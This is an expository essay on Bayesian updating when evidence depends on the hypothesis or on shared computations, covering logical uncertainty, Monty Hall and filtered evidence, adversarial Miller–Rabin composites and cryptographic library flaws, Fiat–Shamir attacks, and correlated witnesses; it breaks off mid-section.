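# Bayesian updating when the evidence depends logically on the hypothesis or on other computations

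## What Bayes' rule takes for granted about evidence

Bayesian updating revises the probability of a hypothesis when new evidence comes in. In statistics and much of philosophy, it is the standard account of how a rational person should learn. Textbooks teach it with coins, urns and medical tests. In these examples, the evidence comes from outside, the learner knows how probable it was under each hypothesis, and the learner's thinking doesn't affect it.

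Much real evidence has a logical tie to the hypothesis, to other evidence or to the learner, and the ordinary Bayesian calculation can then go badly wrong. Someone may have selected the evidence because of what it shows. Ten reports may all trace back to one calculation. The evidence may be a theorem that already followed from the learner's beliefs, or it may come from a computer program that contains a model of the learner.

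### The rule in odds form

The rule is easiest to use with odds. The odds of a hypothesis are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 1 in 100 makes odds of 1 to 99. Write h for the hypothesis, e for the evidence, and P(e | h) for the probability of e given that h is true. Then:

P(h | e) / P(not-h | e) = P(h) / P(not-h) × P(e | h) / P(e | not-h)

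The odds after seeing the evidence equal the odds before seeing it, multiplied by the likelihood ratio. This ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false.

Suppose a disease affects 1 person in 100, and a test is positive for 90% of the people who have it and 5% of the people who don't. The likelihood ratio of a positive result is 0.90 / 0.05 = 18. A random person who tests positive goes from odds of 1 to 99 to odds of 18 to 99, which is a probability of about 15%. If a second test with the same error rates is also positive, and its errors are independent of the first test's, the odds are multiplied by 18 again, to 324 to 99, or about 77%.

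The evidence changes the probability of the hypothesis only through that likelihood ratio of 18. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* also treats the likelihood ratio as carrying the full import of the evidence, but it compares named rivals instead of a hypothesis and its negation. It does this because "the hypothesis is false" often covers theories nobody has thought of yet, and nobody can calculate how probable the evidence is under those.

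### Four assumptions behind the arithmetic

The result in that example depended heavily on the 90% and the 5%, which were given. The Alignment Forum's *Logical Uncertainty* introduces the problem by noting that finding P(e | h) requires knowing what h implies. Working that out can be hard or hopeless. Standard probability theory avoids the difficulty by assuming logical omniscience, the assumption that the reasoner already knows every logical consequence of what it believes.

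*Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016) uses the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of pi to illustrate logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from known facts. Nobody has computed this digit, and most people would give each of the ten candidates a probability of about 1/10. But the definition of pi determines the digit, so a logically omniscient reasoner would give the correct candidate probability 1 and the other nine probability 0. Mathematicians assign probabilities under this kind of uncertainty too. For a large number N that nobody has tested, Yuan gives 1/ln N as a reasonable probability that N is prime, or about 1 in 230 for a hundred-digit number.

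Leonard Savage, a founder of the modern theory of personal probability, saw that this was awkward for his own theory. To comply with the theory, someone who has to bet on a remote digit of pi must compute the digit, even when the computation costs more than the prize. Hacking, a philosopher who took up the problem in 1967, replied that the difficulty is entirely general and not specific to pi.

The likelihood must also account for how the evidence reached the learner. A game-show host who knows where the prize is and always opens an empty door gives the player different evidence from a host who opens a door blindly and happens to find it empty, even though the player sees the same empty door. Not being shown something can also be evidence. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of the problems facing a reasoner that is part of the world it reasons about, describes a game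 in which Alice draws a card, high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states a probability that the card is high, and Alice wants that number to be small. If she shows every low card and hides every high one, a hidden card is certainly high, but if she never shows any card, a hidden card leaves Bob at 50%. Bob sees the back of a card in both cases, so he can't update without knowing the reporting rule, the procedure that decides which true facts reach him.

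Multiplying 18 by 18 was valid only because the two tests' errors were unrelated. Two pieces of evidence are conditionally independent given a hypothesis if, assuming the hypothesis, learning one does not change the probability of the other. Multiplying likelihood ratios requires this to hold both given that the hypothesis is true and given that it is false. The 1919 eclipse measurements, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, come reasonably close to meeting this condition. Two separate expeditions measured how far the Sun bends starlight and got 1.61 and 1.98 arcseconds, where general relativity predicts 1.75 and Newton's theory at most 0.875. Each group took its own photographs, so given the true deflection, a flaw in one group's plates is little evidence of a flaw in the other's. Ten copies of one program's output, by contrast, provide no more evidence than one copy.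 If the output has a likelihood ratio of 18, so do the ten copies together, whereas multiplying would give 18¹⁰, about 3.6 trillion.

Ordinary use of the rule also assumes, though textbooks seldom state it, that the evidence would have been the same whatever the learner believed or chose. A program that predicts the learner and chooses what to reveal based on that prediction breaks this assumption. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to mapping a road that is still under construction, when the builders will see the map and route the road to make it wrong. Better surveying doesn't help, because any map the surveyor could publish would be false.

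A better model fixes some of these problems. A player who knows the host's habits can include them in the likelihoods, and a reader who knows that ten printouts share a source can count them as one piece of evidence. But a better model helps only someone who can work out what it implies, so these fixes again assume logical omniscience. For arithmetic, logicians know exactly how much that assumption requires, and it is more than any computer can do.

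### Proof, Peano arithmetic and coherence

A formal system has axioms, which are its starting statements, and rules for deriving new statements from old ones. *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem for Computer Users* gives the usual definitions. A proof is a finite list of statements in which each is either an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule, and a theorem is any statement that has a proof. A statement is refutable if its negation has a proof. A system is consistent if it never both proves and refutes the same statement, and complete if it proves or refutes every statement it can express.

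Peano arithmetic (PA) is a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. *Every Computably Enumerable Random Real Is Provably Computably Enumerable Random* (2008) uses a version with fifteen basic axioms for adding, multiplying and ordering, plus an induction axiom for every formula. Induction means that if 0 has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. These axioms are enough to reason about computers, because one can code a finished run of a program as a number and verify the run step by step in PA. "The 10¹⁰⁰th digit of pi is 7" becomes a sentence of arithmetic, which PA either proves or refutes, though the proof may be far too long for anyone to write down.

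Something is computable if a program that always finishes can work it out. Whether a given sentence is a theorem of PA is not computable. A program can check all possible proofs in turn and will eventually find a proof of any theorem, but if the sentence has no proof, the search never ends.

Beliefs about sentences are coherent if they obey the probability axioms and respect the logical relations between the sentences. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen, Critch and colleagues, in *Logical Induction* (2016), use three conditions that go back to the logician Haim Gaifman:

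- every theorem has probability 1;
- every refutable sentence has probability 0;
- if the axioms prove that two sentences cannot both be true, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities.

Yuan's version of the probability axioms doesn't mention theorems, but it still requires logical omniscience. A trivial truth gets probability 1, equivalent sentences get equal probabilities, and the probability of A is that of "A and B" plus that of "A and not B". This omniscience follows from the second axiom because, given the axioms of PA, every theorem of PA is equivalent to the trivial truth and so also gets probability 1, however long its proof is.

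A coherent reasoner must be certain of every digit of pi, but it can be unsure of sentences that Peano arithmetic (PA) leaves open. If PA is consistent, one of these is the sentence that PA is consistent. The reasoner can start out doubtful about that sentence and update on learning it.

### Why no program can assign the probabilities

The obstacle is that no program that always finishes can output yes for every theorem of PA and no for every refutable sentence. This is true even if the program may output either answer for sentences that PA leaves open.

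The proof is short if it starts with programs. In *Rosser's Theorem via Turing machines*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses a puzzle he calls the consistent guessing problem, and he credits Stephen Kleene's 1967 textbook with essentially the same argument. As *the consistent guessing problem is easier than the halting* states the puzzle, the input is any program that returns true, returns false or runs for ever. A guesser must always answer true or false. The guess has to match whatever the program returns, but either guess is acceptable if the program runs for ever.

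Suppose somebody had a program, the guesser, that always finishes and correctly guesses the answer of any program that returns true or false. We could then write a program, D, that runs the guesser on its own text and returns the opposite of the guess. (Standard programming techniques let a program contain its own text.) D finishes because the guesser does, but the guess about D's answer is wrong, so no such guesser can exist.

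Suppose a program S answers yes to every theorem of PA and no to every refutable sentence. Take any program M and give S the sentence "M returns true". If M returns true, PA proves the sentence by verifying the run, so S answers yes. If M returns false, PA refutes the sentence by verifying the run, since M cannot return both, so S answers no. S would therefore solve the consistent guessing problem, which no program can solve.

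Logicians call such a pair of sets computably inseparable. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) cites a 1958 paper by Raymond Smullyan for the result. It holds for PA and every other consistent theory with a computable set of axioms and enough arithmetic for Gödel's incompleteness argument to apply.

No program can sort theorems from refutable sentences, so no program can compute, to any desired accuracy, a function P that gives 1 to every theorem and 0 to every refutable sentence. If a program could compute P, it could do so to within a quarter and answer yes when the result is above one half and no otherwise. Theorems would come out at three quarters or more and refutable sentences at one quarter or less, so the program would sort them. This argument uses only the values P gives to theorems and refutable sentences, not the condition about adding probabilities.

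Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, reach the same fact from philosophy of science. Hilary Putnam wanted an inductive logic with a language rich enough for science and probabilities that a learning machine could use. The paper shows that no inductive logic can have both if its language contains arithmetic. The proof starts with any additive probability function that gives probability 1 to the theorems of Peano arithmetic (PA). The authors then go through the sentences one at a time, keeping either the sentence or its negation so that everything kept so far has positive joint probability. The result is a complete and consistent extension of PA, and by Gödel's incompleteness theorem no program can produce one. Their theorem also rules out functions that a program can approximate only from below, or only from above.

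Many systems of inductive logic also require the probability that some number has a given property to be the limit, as n grows, of the probability that one of the first n numbers has it. Mercier and colleagues prove that, with this condition added, the probability function must give 1 to every true sentence of arithmetic and 0 to every false one, including all those that PA leaves open. By Alfred Tarski's theorem on truth, no formula of arithmetic can define such a function, so no program can compute it.

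A program that is allowed to answer "don't know" can avoid mistakes by always giving that answer. But Imamura shows that no program that always finishes can be right about every sentence PA settles, with or without that option. A program that may run forever can be right about all of them by searching for a proof of the sentence and a proof of its negation side by side, and reporting whichever it finds. However, it never stops on sentences PA leaves open, and someone waiting for an answer has no general way to tell a slow case from an endless one. Using a weaker language also removes the obstacle. Presburger arithmetic, which has addition but no multiplication, is decidable, so a program can in principle give the correct answer about every one of its sentences.

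Mercier and colleagues find coherent probability functions over PA that are limit-computable, meaning that a program's successive guesses settle on the right value. They go through the sentences in order and add each one to the axioms unless what is already there refutes it, in which case they add its negation. Sentences in the finished collection get probability 1 and all others get 0. Mixing several such collections, each starting from different empirical claims, gives probabilities in between, which evidence can then change. However, no one can tell at any stage how far the current guess is from the final value, or even whether it is too high or too low. Statisticians also rely on limits, but their large-sample theorems come with rates of convergence, and nothing similar exists here. Mercier and colleagues conclude that such a function is as useless to finite beings as one that arithmetic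 cannot define, which seems right for a prior that someone has to use by a deadline.

Demski and Garrabrant say the remaining choice is between an uncomputable distribution and one that is inconsistent with the theory. Anything that runs on a computer has to use the second. Mercier and colleagues suggest a weaker requirement for such a reasoner than knowing every theorem of PA: once it has learned A and that A implies B, it should give B probability 1.

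## Evidence chosen by someone who knows the answer, and claims built to pass a test

Applying Bayes' rule can go wrong even when the mathematics is easy. The best-known case is the Monty Hall problem. A car is behind one of three doors and goats are behind the others. The player picks door 1. The host, who knows where the car is, must open a different door that has a goat behind it. He opens door 3 and asks whether the player wants to switch to door 2.

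Gill (2010), in *The Monty Hall Problem is not a Probability Puzzle*, traces the puzzle to two letters that the biostatistician Steve Selvin published in 1975. The puzzle became famous in 1990, when Marilyn vos Savant told readers of *Parade* magazine to switch doors and started an argument that Wikipedia's editors were still having twenty years later.

The argument against her leaves out how the player learned that the car isn't behind door 3. It is an ordinary Bayesian update on that fact alone. Doors 1 and 2 were equally likely to begin with, so each now has a probability of 1/2.

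### How the answer depends on the host

If the car is behind door 2, the host has no choice and must open door 3. If it is behind door 1, he can open either of the others. Let q be the probability that he opens door 3 in that case. The probability of seeing door 3 open is then q if the car is behind door 1, 1 if it is behind door 2 and 0 if it is behind door 3. The three doors started out equal, so the new probabilities are in the ratio q : 1 : 0, and

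P(car behind door 1 | host opens door 3) = q / (1 + q)

The same reasoning gives (1 − q) / (2 − q) when he opens door 2.

| Host's habit | Door 1, after he opens door 3 | Door 1, after he opens door 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Avoids door 3 if he can (q = 0) | 0 | 1/2 |
| Tosses a fair coin (q = 1/2) | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Opens door 3 if he can (q = 1) | 1/2 | 0 |

The middle row gives the textbook answer, where switching wins two times in three. The intuitive answer of 1/2 is right only if q = 1. Even with that host, the argument for 1/2 fails when door 2 is opened, because the player should then be certain that the car is behind door 3.

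A player can tell that something is wrong with the argument without knowing q. The same argument applies whichever door the host opens, so it would always raise the probability of door 1 from 1/3 to 1/2. But a player who knows in advance that she will assign door 1 a probability of 1/2 should already do so. The correct answers instead average to the original 1/3. The host opens door 3 with probability (1 + q)/3 and door 2 with probability (2 − q)/3, so the average weighted by these probabilities is q/3 + (1 − q)/3 = 1/3.

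Grünwald and Halpern, in *Updating Probabilities* (2003), discuss an older puzzle with the same structure. Two of three prisoners will be executed, and one of the three asks the jailer to name another prisoner who will die. If he updates only on the fact that the named prisoner will die, his own chance of execution falls from 2/3 to 1/2 whichever name the jailer gives, so he could have made the same update without asking.

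The player usually doesn't know q. If she has no reason to think that the host prefers either door, she should use the average value, 1/2, and switching wins with probability 2/3. An easy mistake is to average 1/(1 + q), the chance that switching wins, instead. If she thinks every value of q equally likely, this gives the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69. That average ignores the evidence that an open door 3 gives about the host, since hosts with a high q open it more often. Gill reports that a widely cited 1991 paper by Morgan and colleagues got the case of a symmetric prior wrong, and that two Wikipedia editors noticed the error only 20 years later.

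Gill prefers not to assign a probability to the host's habits. A player who picks her first door at random and then always switches wins exactly when her first pick was wrong, which has probability 2/3 whatever the host does. Gill also shows that no strategy guarantees more, since no player can win more than 2/3 of the time against a host who hides the car at random and chooses at random when he could open either of two doors. *Monty Hall problem revisited once more* (2018) points out that knowing the host's bias would not help a player who had to decide, before a door opened, whether to switch. The 2/3 guarantee does depend on the random first pick. If the host knew that she always started with door 1, he could always put the car there, and switching would always lose.

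### Updating on the report

The remedy is to update on the report rather than on the fact reported. In Monty Hall, the report is that this host, following his own rule, opened door 3. Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrates this in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (Read the Sequences) with a coin that is equally likely to land heads 2/3 of the time or 1/3 of the time. Someone flips it ten times and then says that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads, and the problem is to work out how likely it is that the coin favours heads.

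Each head doubles the odds, so three heads seem to give 8 to 1. Yudkowsky's answer is that the probability could be almost anything, because it depends on how the speaker chose which flips to mention. Three possible reporting rules give very different numbers:

- If the speaker decided before flipping to report on those three flips, the probability is 8/9, or 89%.
- If the speaker names three heads at random whenever there are at least three, it is about 59%. A coin that favours heads produces at least three heads in ten flips 99.7% of the time, but the other coin does so 70% of the time, so the report barely separates them.
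- If the speaker names every head, the other seven flips were tails, and the probability is 1/17, or 6%.

The speaker's sentence is true in all three cases. True evidence that somebody has selected in this way is called filtered evidence.

*A Computational Account of Epistemic Vigilance* (Fang, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) models this with Bayesian listeners. Its example is an investigator with pharmaceutical funding who truthfully reports that some patients improved but omits that most did not. In the model, credulous listeners, who assume that the speaker wants to inform them, learn quickly from cooperative speakers but are easily misled by persuasive ones. Vigilant listeners, who allow for an agenda and consider what else the speaker could have said, learn more slowly but recover the truth more accurately, even from a speaker who only wants to persuade. Vigilance requires the listener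 to work out what else the speaker could have said, which is much harder when the selected facts are theorems.

Yudkowsky warns against dismissing every unwelcome argument on the grounds that an opponent selected it. Someone who already knows the best arguments for her own side has no reason to infer that the opponent is hiding others she hasn't heard, so the selected fact still counts against her position.

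### When the reporting rule can be ignored

To update on the report, the learner needs a list of everything the reporter might say in each situation, with probabilities. Grünwald and Halpern call this the sophisticated space. The naive space lists only the ways the world might be, such as the three positions of the car, and is much smaller. The sophisticated space is sometimes impossible to write down in advance. In one of their examples, a lost soldier radios headquarters and hears that if she is in Red territory, the odds are 3 to 1 that she is in the headquarters company's area. She could hardly have listed beforehand all such messages she might have received.

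Statisticians have a condition under which the naive space is good enough. Suppose that a reporter tells the learner that the truth lies in some set A of possibilities. The condition, called coarsening at random, is that the reporter was equally likely to say this in every possibility that belongs to A:

P(report A | x) = P(report A | y) for all x and y in A

If this holds, the report is equally likely under every possibility it leaves open. The learner can therefore rule out the other possibilities and leave the relative probabilities of the remaining ones unchanged.

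In Monty Hall, if the player has picked door 1 and the host opens door 3, the host is in effect reporting that the car is behind door 1 or door 2. The host makes this report with probability q if the car is behind door 1 and with probability 1 if it is behind door 2. The condition requires these probabilities to be equal, so q must be 1. The same condition requires q = 0 when applied to the host opening door 2, so no host can satisfy it for both doors.

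The shortcut is correct if the host tosses a fair coin to choose which of the two goat doors to open, before the player has picked a door. Door 3 then opens half the time if the car is behind door 1 and half the time if it is behind door 2, so once it opens, doors 1 and 2 each have a probability of 1/2. This is a game-show version of an example in *An Algorithmic and a Geometric Characterization of Coarsening at Random* (Gill and Grünwald, 2008). The shortcut fails in the usual game because the host is not allowed to open the player's door, and it can also fail in this version if the coin is biased.

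Grünwald and Halpern mainly found that coarsening at random holds rather rarely. It is guaranteed, whatever the probabilities, only if the possible reports never overlap, as with a thermometer that shows whole degrees. With exactly two possible reports that overlap, it can't hold for both unless the overlap has probability 0 or 1. *Robust Probability Updating* (2015) gives an example in which someone rolls a die and says either that the result is between 1 and 4 or that it is between 3 and 6, tossing a coin to choose if both are true. A naive learner who hears "between 1 and 4" gives a roll of 3 or 4 a probability of 1/2. The right answer is 1/3, because a roll of 3 or 4 would have led to the other report half the time. No other way of choosing between the two reports would make the naive answer right for both.

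With three possible reports, the condition can hold only in a few special arrangements. In one, there are always exactly two true reports, as with the host who tosses a coin before the player picks.

Statisticians use such a demanding condition mainly because missing data sometimes satisfy it. If a researcher picks a measuring instrument at random, without regard to the true value, and reports whatever it shows, coarsening at random holds automatically. In a drug trial, it holds if patients drop out for reasons unrelated to how the drug affected them. But Grünwald and Halpern cite a real trial in which physicians judged that the drug affected the dropouts very differently from the patients who stayed. The reports alone can't show whether the condition holds, because Gill, van der Laan and Robins proved in 1997 that any pattern of reports is compatible with it. Gill and Grünwald expect coarsening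 at random to be very rare in practice except when it comes from picking an instrument at random.

*Robust Probability Updating* proposes update rules for a learner who doesn't know the reporting rule. Grünwald and Halpern note that in many situations, ignoring the extra information does better than updating naively on it. A Monty Hall player who leaves door 1 at 1/3 is exactly right if the host flips a fair coin when he has a choice of doors, and right on average for any other host. Ignoring the information seems a better default than updating naively whenever the reporter knows the answer and has any freedom in what to say.

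### The Miller–Rabin test

In the Monty Hall problem, the host knows the truth and chooses the evidence. When a test is public, the claim can instead depend on the test, because someone can choose a claim that will pass. Tests for prime numbers are a clear example, since mathematicians have proved how often the standard test can be wrong.

Many cryptographic programs need prime numbers hundreds of digits long. Proving that a number is prime tends to be slow, so they usually run the Miller–Rabin test, which checks for signs that it isn't. To test an odd number n, the program picks a smaller number a, called the base. It halves n − 1 until it reaches an odd number d. It then computes the remainder when aᵈ is divided by n and repeatedly squares it, taking the remainder on division by n each time, until the exponent of a is (n − 1)/2.

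If n is prime, either the first remainder is 1 or one of the remainders is n − 1. This is because, for prime n, a raised to the power n − 1 leaves remainder 1 (Fermat's little theorem), and the only remainders whose squares leave remainder 1 are 1 and n − 1. So a number that fits the pattern passes the round, and one that doesn't must be composite, meaning a product of smaller numbers.

Some composite numbers also pass, such as 2047, which is 23 × 89. Here n − 1 is 2 × 1023, so d is 1023. With base 2, 2¹¹ is 2048, which leaves remainder 1 when divided by 2047. Since 1023 is a multiple of 11, 2¹⁰²³ also leaves remainder 1, so 2047 passes with base 2, though it fails with base 3.

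An odd composite number above 9 passes the test for at most a quarter of the possible bases, and a prime always passes. If a program picks its bases at random, each pass therefore has a likelihood ratio of at least 4 in favour of "prime". Picking a new random base each round also makes the rounds independent for any given number, so ten passes multiply the odds by at least 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576.

About 1 in 355 random odd numbers of 1024 bits (about 308 digits) is prime, so the prior odds are 1 to 354. After ten passes, the odds are at least 1,048,576 to 354, or about 2,960 to 1, so the probability that the number is composite is at most about 0.034%.

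That figure assumes every composite number is as hard to detect as the worst one, but most are much easier. *Prime and Prejudice* (Albrecht, Massimo and colleagues, 2018) quotes a bound for randomly chosen numbers, which is about 2⁻¹⁷⁵ for ten rounds at this size. Three rounds are enough to bring it below 2⁻⁸⁰, a common target in cryptography.

### Numbers built to pass

Now suppose the program always uses the same list of bases and the number comes from a stranger. Anyone who reads the program's code can find the bases and look for a composite number that passes the test for all of them. Mathematicians have published methods for constructing such numbers. The limit of 1/4 doesn't help, because it applies only to random bases.

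Say that the learner gives a prior probability of 0.1% to the number being a composite built for these bases. Primes have about 0.28%, and ordinary composites have nearly all the rest. The ordinary composites weren't chosen with the bases in mind, so it is reasonable to let them fail about as often as they would against random bases. After ten rounds, practically none of them are left. The primes and the built composites all pass, and the probability that the number is composite is

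0.1 / (0.1 + 0.28) ≈ 26%

Another ten passes with bases from the list, or another thousand, would leave the probability at 26%, because a further pass has a likelihood ratio of 1 once the ordinary composites have been ruled out. Someone who kept multiplying by 4 for every round would be too confident by a factor of almost 800 after the tenth. The passes aren't conditionally independent given that the number is composite, because if a composite passes with ten of the fixed bases, somebody probably built it to pass with all of them.

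Picking the bases at random after the number arrives fixes this. A composite built to pass the test then passes each round at most a quarter of the time, like any other composite, and ten passes bring the probability of "composite" back down to at most 0.034%. Gill's player protects herself in the same way by making her first pick at random, because the host can't arrange the stage around a choice she hasn't made yet.

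### Primality tests in real software

Albrecht and colleagues examined how widely used cryptographic libraries handle numbers supplied by an attacker and found that most were not robust, for various reasons.

OpenSSL, the most widely used open-source library of its kind, picked its bases at random. But it set the number of rounds from the error bound for randomly chosen numbers, so it ran only two rounds on a 2048-bit number. The team constructed composites that passed with probability 1/16, although the documentation gave a failure rate below 2⁻⁸⁰. An attacker who sends sixteen such composites has about a 64% chance of getting at least one accepted. Guaranteeing a failure rate of at most 2⁻⁸⁰ for every number takes 40 rounds rather than two.

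GNU GMP, an arithmetic library, appeared to use random bases, but its random-number generator started from the same state every time, so the bases depended only on the number being tested. The researchers built a 1024-bit composite that always passed tests of up to 15 rounds, the minimum that GMP's documentation recommended. Cryptlib, LibTomCrypt, WolfSSL and a JavaScript library called JSBN drew their bases from fixed lists of primes. Drawing at random from a fixed list doesn't help if the composite passes for every base on the list, and the researchers found composites that these libraries always accepted.

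These numbers matter in the Diffie–Hellman method, which lets two parties agree on a secret key over an open line using a public prime. A composite in place of the prime can let whoever planted it work out the key. The developers of socat, a data-transfer tool, found that its built-in 1024-bit "prime" was not prime, and since nobody knew how it had been chosen, they could not rule out a deliberate trapdoor. OpenSSL's Diffie–Hellman checks were not vulnerable to the attack, because they also require (p − 1)/2 to be prime and the team's methods couldn't produce composites that met both requirements.

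Several developers responded before the paper came out. WolfSSL moved to pseudorandom bases and more rounds. Botan increased its rounds and added a second kind of test, and Bouncy Castle replaced its check with a list of approved parameters. LibTomMath and LibTomCrypt planned to drop their fixed bases. GMP and Cryptlib did not change, OpenSSL's default settings remained weak against hostile inputs, and JSBN's developers did not reply. In *A Performant, Misuse-Resistant API for Primality Testing*, Massimo and Paterson later designed a test that takes only the number as input, so the caller can't choose too few rounds. Its guarantee covers every input, not just random ones.

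Albrecht and colleagues recommend a different test, Baillie–PSW. It combines one Miller–Rabin round in base 2 with a Lucas test, which checks a different property of primes. Catacomb's developers switched their library to it because of the paper, although they had already been using 32 rounds with random bases. No composite below 2⁶⁴ passes Baillie–PSW, and nobody has found a larger one that does. But nobody has proved that none exist, and the number theorist Carl Pomerance has an argument that there are infinitely many.

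The two remedies rest on different kinds of evidence. With random bases, a theorem limits the chance of error for every number, even one chosen by an attacker. The usual form of Baillie–PSW is deterministic, so a user who relies on it is assuming that the attacker doesn't know a composite that passes. That assumption seems safe after decades of searching, but whether such a composite exists is an open question, and an attacker who found one could fool the test every time.

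### Challenges computed from the claim

In GMP, the bases depended on the number under test by accident. Cryptographers deliberately create a similar dependence in the Fiat–Shamir transformation, which dates from 1986.

Some proofs let a verifier check that a long computation gave a certain result without repeating the whole computation. In the interactive version, the prover first sends a message that commits him to the details. The verifier then picks a random challenge, which the prover has to answer. If the claim is false, only a tiny fraction of the possible challenges have an answer that the verifier would accept. The verifier is therefore very unlikely to accept a false claim, provided that the prover can't foresee the challenge when he commits himself.

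The Fiat–Shamir transformation removes the conversation by having the prover compute the challenge himself. He applies a hash function to the claim and his first message. A hash function is a fixed, public program that turns any input into a scrambled-looking string of a set length. Anybody can check the complete proof later.

The usual security argument treats the outputs of the hash function as independent random values. Even then, the prover can try different first messages until he gets a convenient challenge. But if each try succeeds with probability 2⁻¹²⁸, the chance that any of 2⁶⁰ tries succeeds is only about 2⁻⁶⁸. The outputs are actually as fixed as the digits of pi, and calling them random means that the prover can't predict them before computing them.

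In 2025, Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov published an attack on a proof system that had seemed safe because of this argument. Claims in such a system have the form "this program gives this output", and in the attack the cheating prover supplies the program. He can include in it the hash function that produces the challenge, which lets him build a false claim together with a proof that passes its own challenge. Switching to another hash function doesn't stop him, because he can write a new program that includes the new one.

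The security argument doesn't cover this possibility because it assumes that the hash function is truly random. No program could contain a copy of a truly random function, which has no short description, but a real hash function is a short program that another program can contain.

The attack undermines the inference from "this system would be secure if the hash values were random" to "this system is secure with a good hash function". How random the challenge is depends on the claim as well as on the hash function, and for some claims a false proof passes with probability 1. The attack does not find a pattern in the outputs of any hash function. For a claim that nobody has built around the hash function, it gives no reason to think that a false proof would pass more often than the random model predicts.

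Cryptographers disagree about how much this matters in practice. *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, a post on Bruce Schneier's website, notes that dozens of papers since 1986 have described odd circumstances in which the transformation fails. Schneier regards the new case as only slightly less contrived and doesn't expect it to lead to a real-world break. Matthew Green is more worried, and argues in *How to prove false statements part 2* (2025) that idealised models of hash functions sometimes make people confident in schemes that are totally insecure in the real world. An attacker has little room for this trick when a system verifies one program written by its own developers. The risk is greater when the system accepts programs from strangers, because the attacker can then choose the claim.

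## Pieces of evidence that come from the same computation

Results that come from the same computation can all be wrong together. Someone may cause this deliberately, by constructing a composite number that passes a primality test with fixed bases, but it can also happen without any cheating. Two laboratories may run the same flawed program, or ten websites may copy the same table. A learner who knows the results share a source can count them as one piece of evidence. More often, she thinks they are probably independent but isn't sure.

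### Ten results and a 10% doubt

Suppose a result is positive with probability 0.8 if a hypothesis is true and 0.2 if it is false. Each positive result then has a likelihood ratio of 4. Ten independent positive results have a combined ratio of 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, which turns odds of 1 to 1,000 into odds of about 1,000 to 1.

Now suppose there is a 10% chance, whether or not the hypothesis is true, that all ten results are copies of one computation. Ten positives can then come about either through ten separate computations or through one computation and nine copies:

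P(ten positives | true) = 0.9 × 0.8¹⁰ + 0.1 × 0.8 ≈ 0.0966 + 0.0800 = 0.1766

P(ten positives | false) = 0.9 × 0.2¹⁰ + 0.1 × 0.2 ≈ 0.0000001 + 0.0200 = 0.0200

The likelihood ratio is about 9 instead of about a million, and odds of 1 to 1,000 become only about 1 to 113.

Nearly all of the damage comes from the case where the hypothesis is false. Ten separate computations would then all be wrong about once in ten million tries. But there is a 2% chance of one wrong answer copied ten times, and it stays at 2% however many copies arrive. Since the probability of the evidence can't exceed 1 if the hypothesis is true, no number of positive results can push the ratio above 1 / 0.02 = 50. It doesn't even get that far:

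| Positive results, none negative | Ratio if certainly independent | Ratio with a 10% chance of copying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 16 | 11.7 |
| 4 | 256 | 20.9 |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 8.8 |
| 20 | about 1.1 × 10¹² | 4.5 |

The ratio is highest with four results. As more are added, it falls back towards 4, its value for a single result, because unanimous agreement is evidence of copying. Even if the hypothesis is true, ten separate computations would all come out positive only 11% of the time.

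Nine positive results and one negative should make the learner far more confident in the hypothesis than ten positives would. Exact copies can't disagree, so the mixed results rule out copying, and the ratio is 4⁹ / 4, or 65,536.

A smaller chance of copying raises the cap but doesn't remove it. With a 1% chance of copying, ten positives have a likelihood ratio of about 57. With a chance of one in a million, the ratio is about 355,000, a third of what multiplying the ten separate ratios gives. The possibility of copying is negligible only if it is much less likely than ten separate computations all going wrong by coincidence. Assuming independence by default, as mathematicians often do when they know of no connection between two quantities, may give a sensible first estimate, but it doesn't justify odds of a million to one.

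### When witnesses agree too well

Pieces of evidence can share a source without being exact copies of each other. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) analyses cases where a rare hidden failure affects every result at once. One example is a police line-up. In an experiment that Gunn and colleagues cite, witnesses failed to pick out the real culprit 48% of the time. They estimate that a witness picks an innocent suspect about 13% of the time. They then suppose that 1% of line-ups are biased, perhaps because the suspect stands out, and that each witness at a biased line-up picks the suspect with probability 0.9, whether or not the suspect is guilty.

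If the suspect starts with a 50% chance of being guilty, three unanimous witnesses raise this to about 94%. A fourth witness who agrees lowers it, and no number of unanimous witnesses can raise it to 95%. If only one line-up in ten thousand is biased, the probability of guilt peaks at five witnesses, and ten unanimous witnesses are less convincing than three.

When results are copied, the likelihood ratio falls back to 4 because the one real result still counts as evidence. In a biased line-up, the witnesses would pick the suspect whether or not the suspect was guilty, so their identifications provide no evidence and the probability of guilt falls back towards 50%.

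Gunn and colleagues connect this to a rule of ancient Jewish law, under which a court of 23 judges had to acquit a defendant if all 23 voted for a death sentence. The reason given in the Talmud is that a death sentence had to wait until the next day in case new points emerged for the defence. The rule also makes statistical sense in the model, because a unanimous vote would suggest that something had gone wrong with the trial. However, the numbers for the court are partly guesses, and judges who talk to one another aren't independent even at a fair trial.

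Gunn and colleagues' last example is the Miller–Rabin primality test. Even with random bases, every round runs on the same machine, so a cosmic ray that flips one bit of the program in memory could make it accept every composite number. From data on memory errors, they estimate that a given bit has a chance of about 2.6 × 10⁻¹³ of flipping in a month. After 21 rounds, that chance is larger than the chance that a working machine accepts the worst possible composite. Further rounds therefore do little. Running 64 rounds should bring the error down to 2⁻¹²⁸, but the actual error remains more than 2⁸⁰ times higher. Error-correcting memory removes most of the problem.

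### Independence with three or more hypotheses

Programmers building expert systems, programs meant to reason like a specialist, ran into a different difficulty with independence in the 1970s. PROSPECTOR, which advised on where to look for minerals, used an updating method that Duda, Hart and Nilsson published in 1976. The method multiplied likelihood ratios, on the assumption that the pieces of evidence were conditionally independent both given the hypothesis and given its negation.

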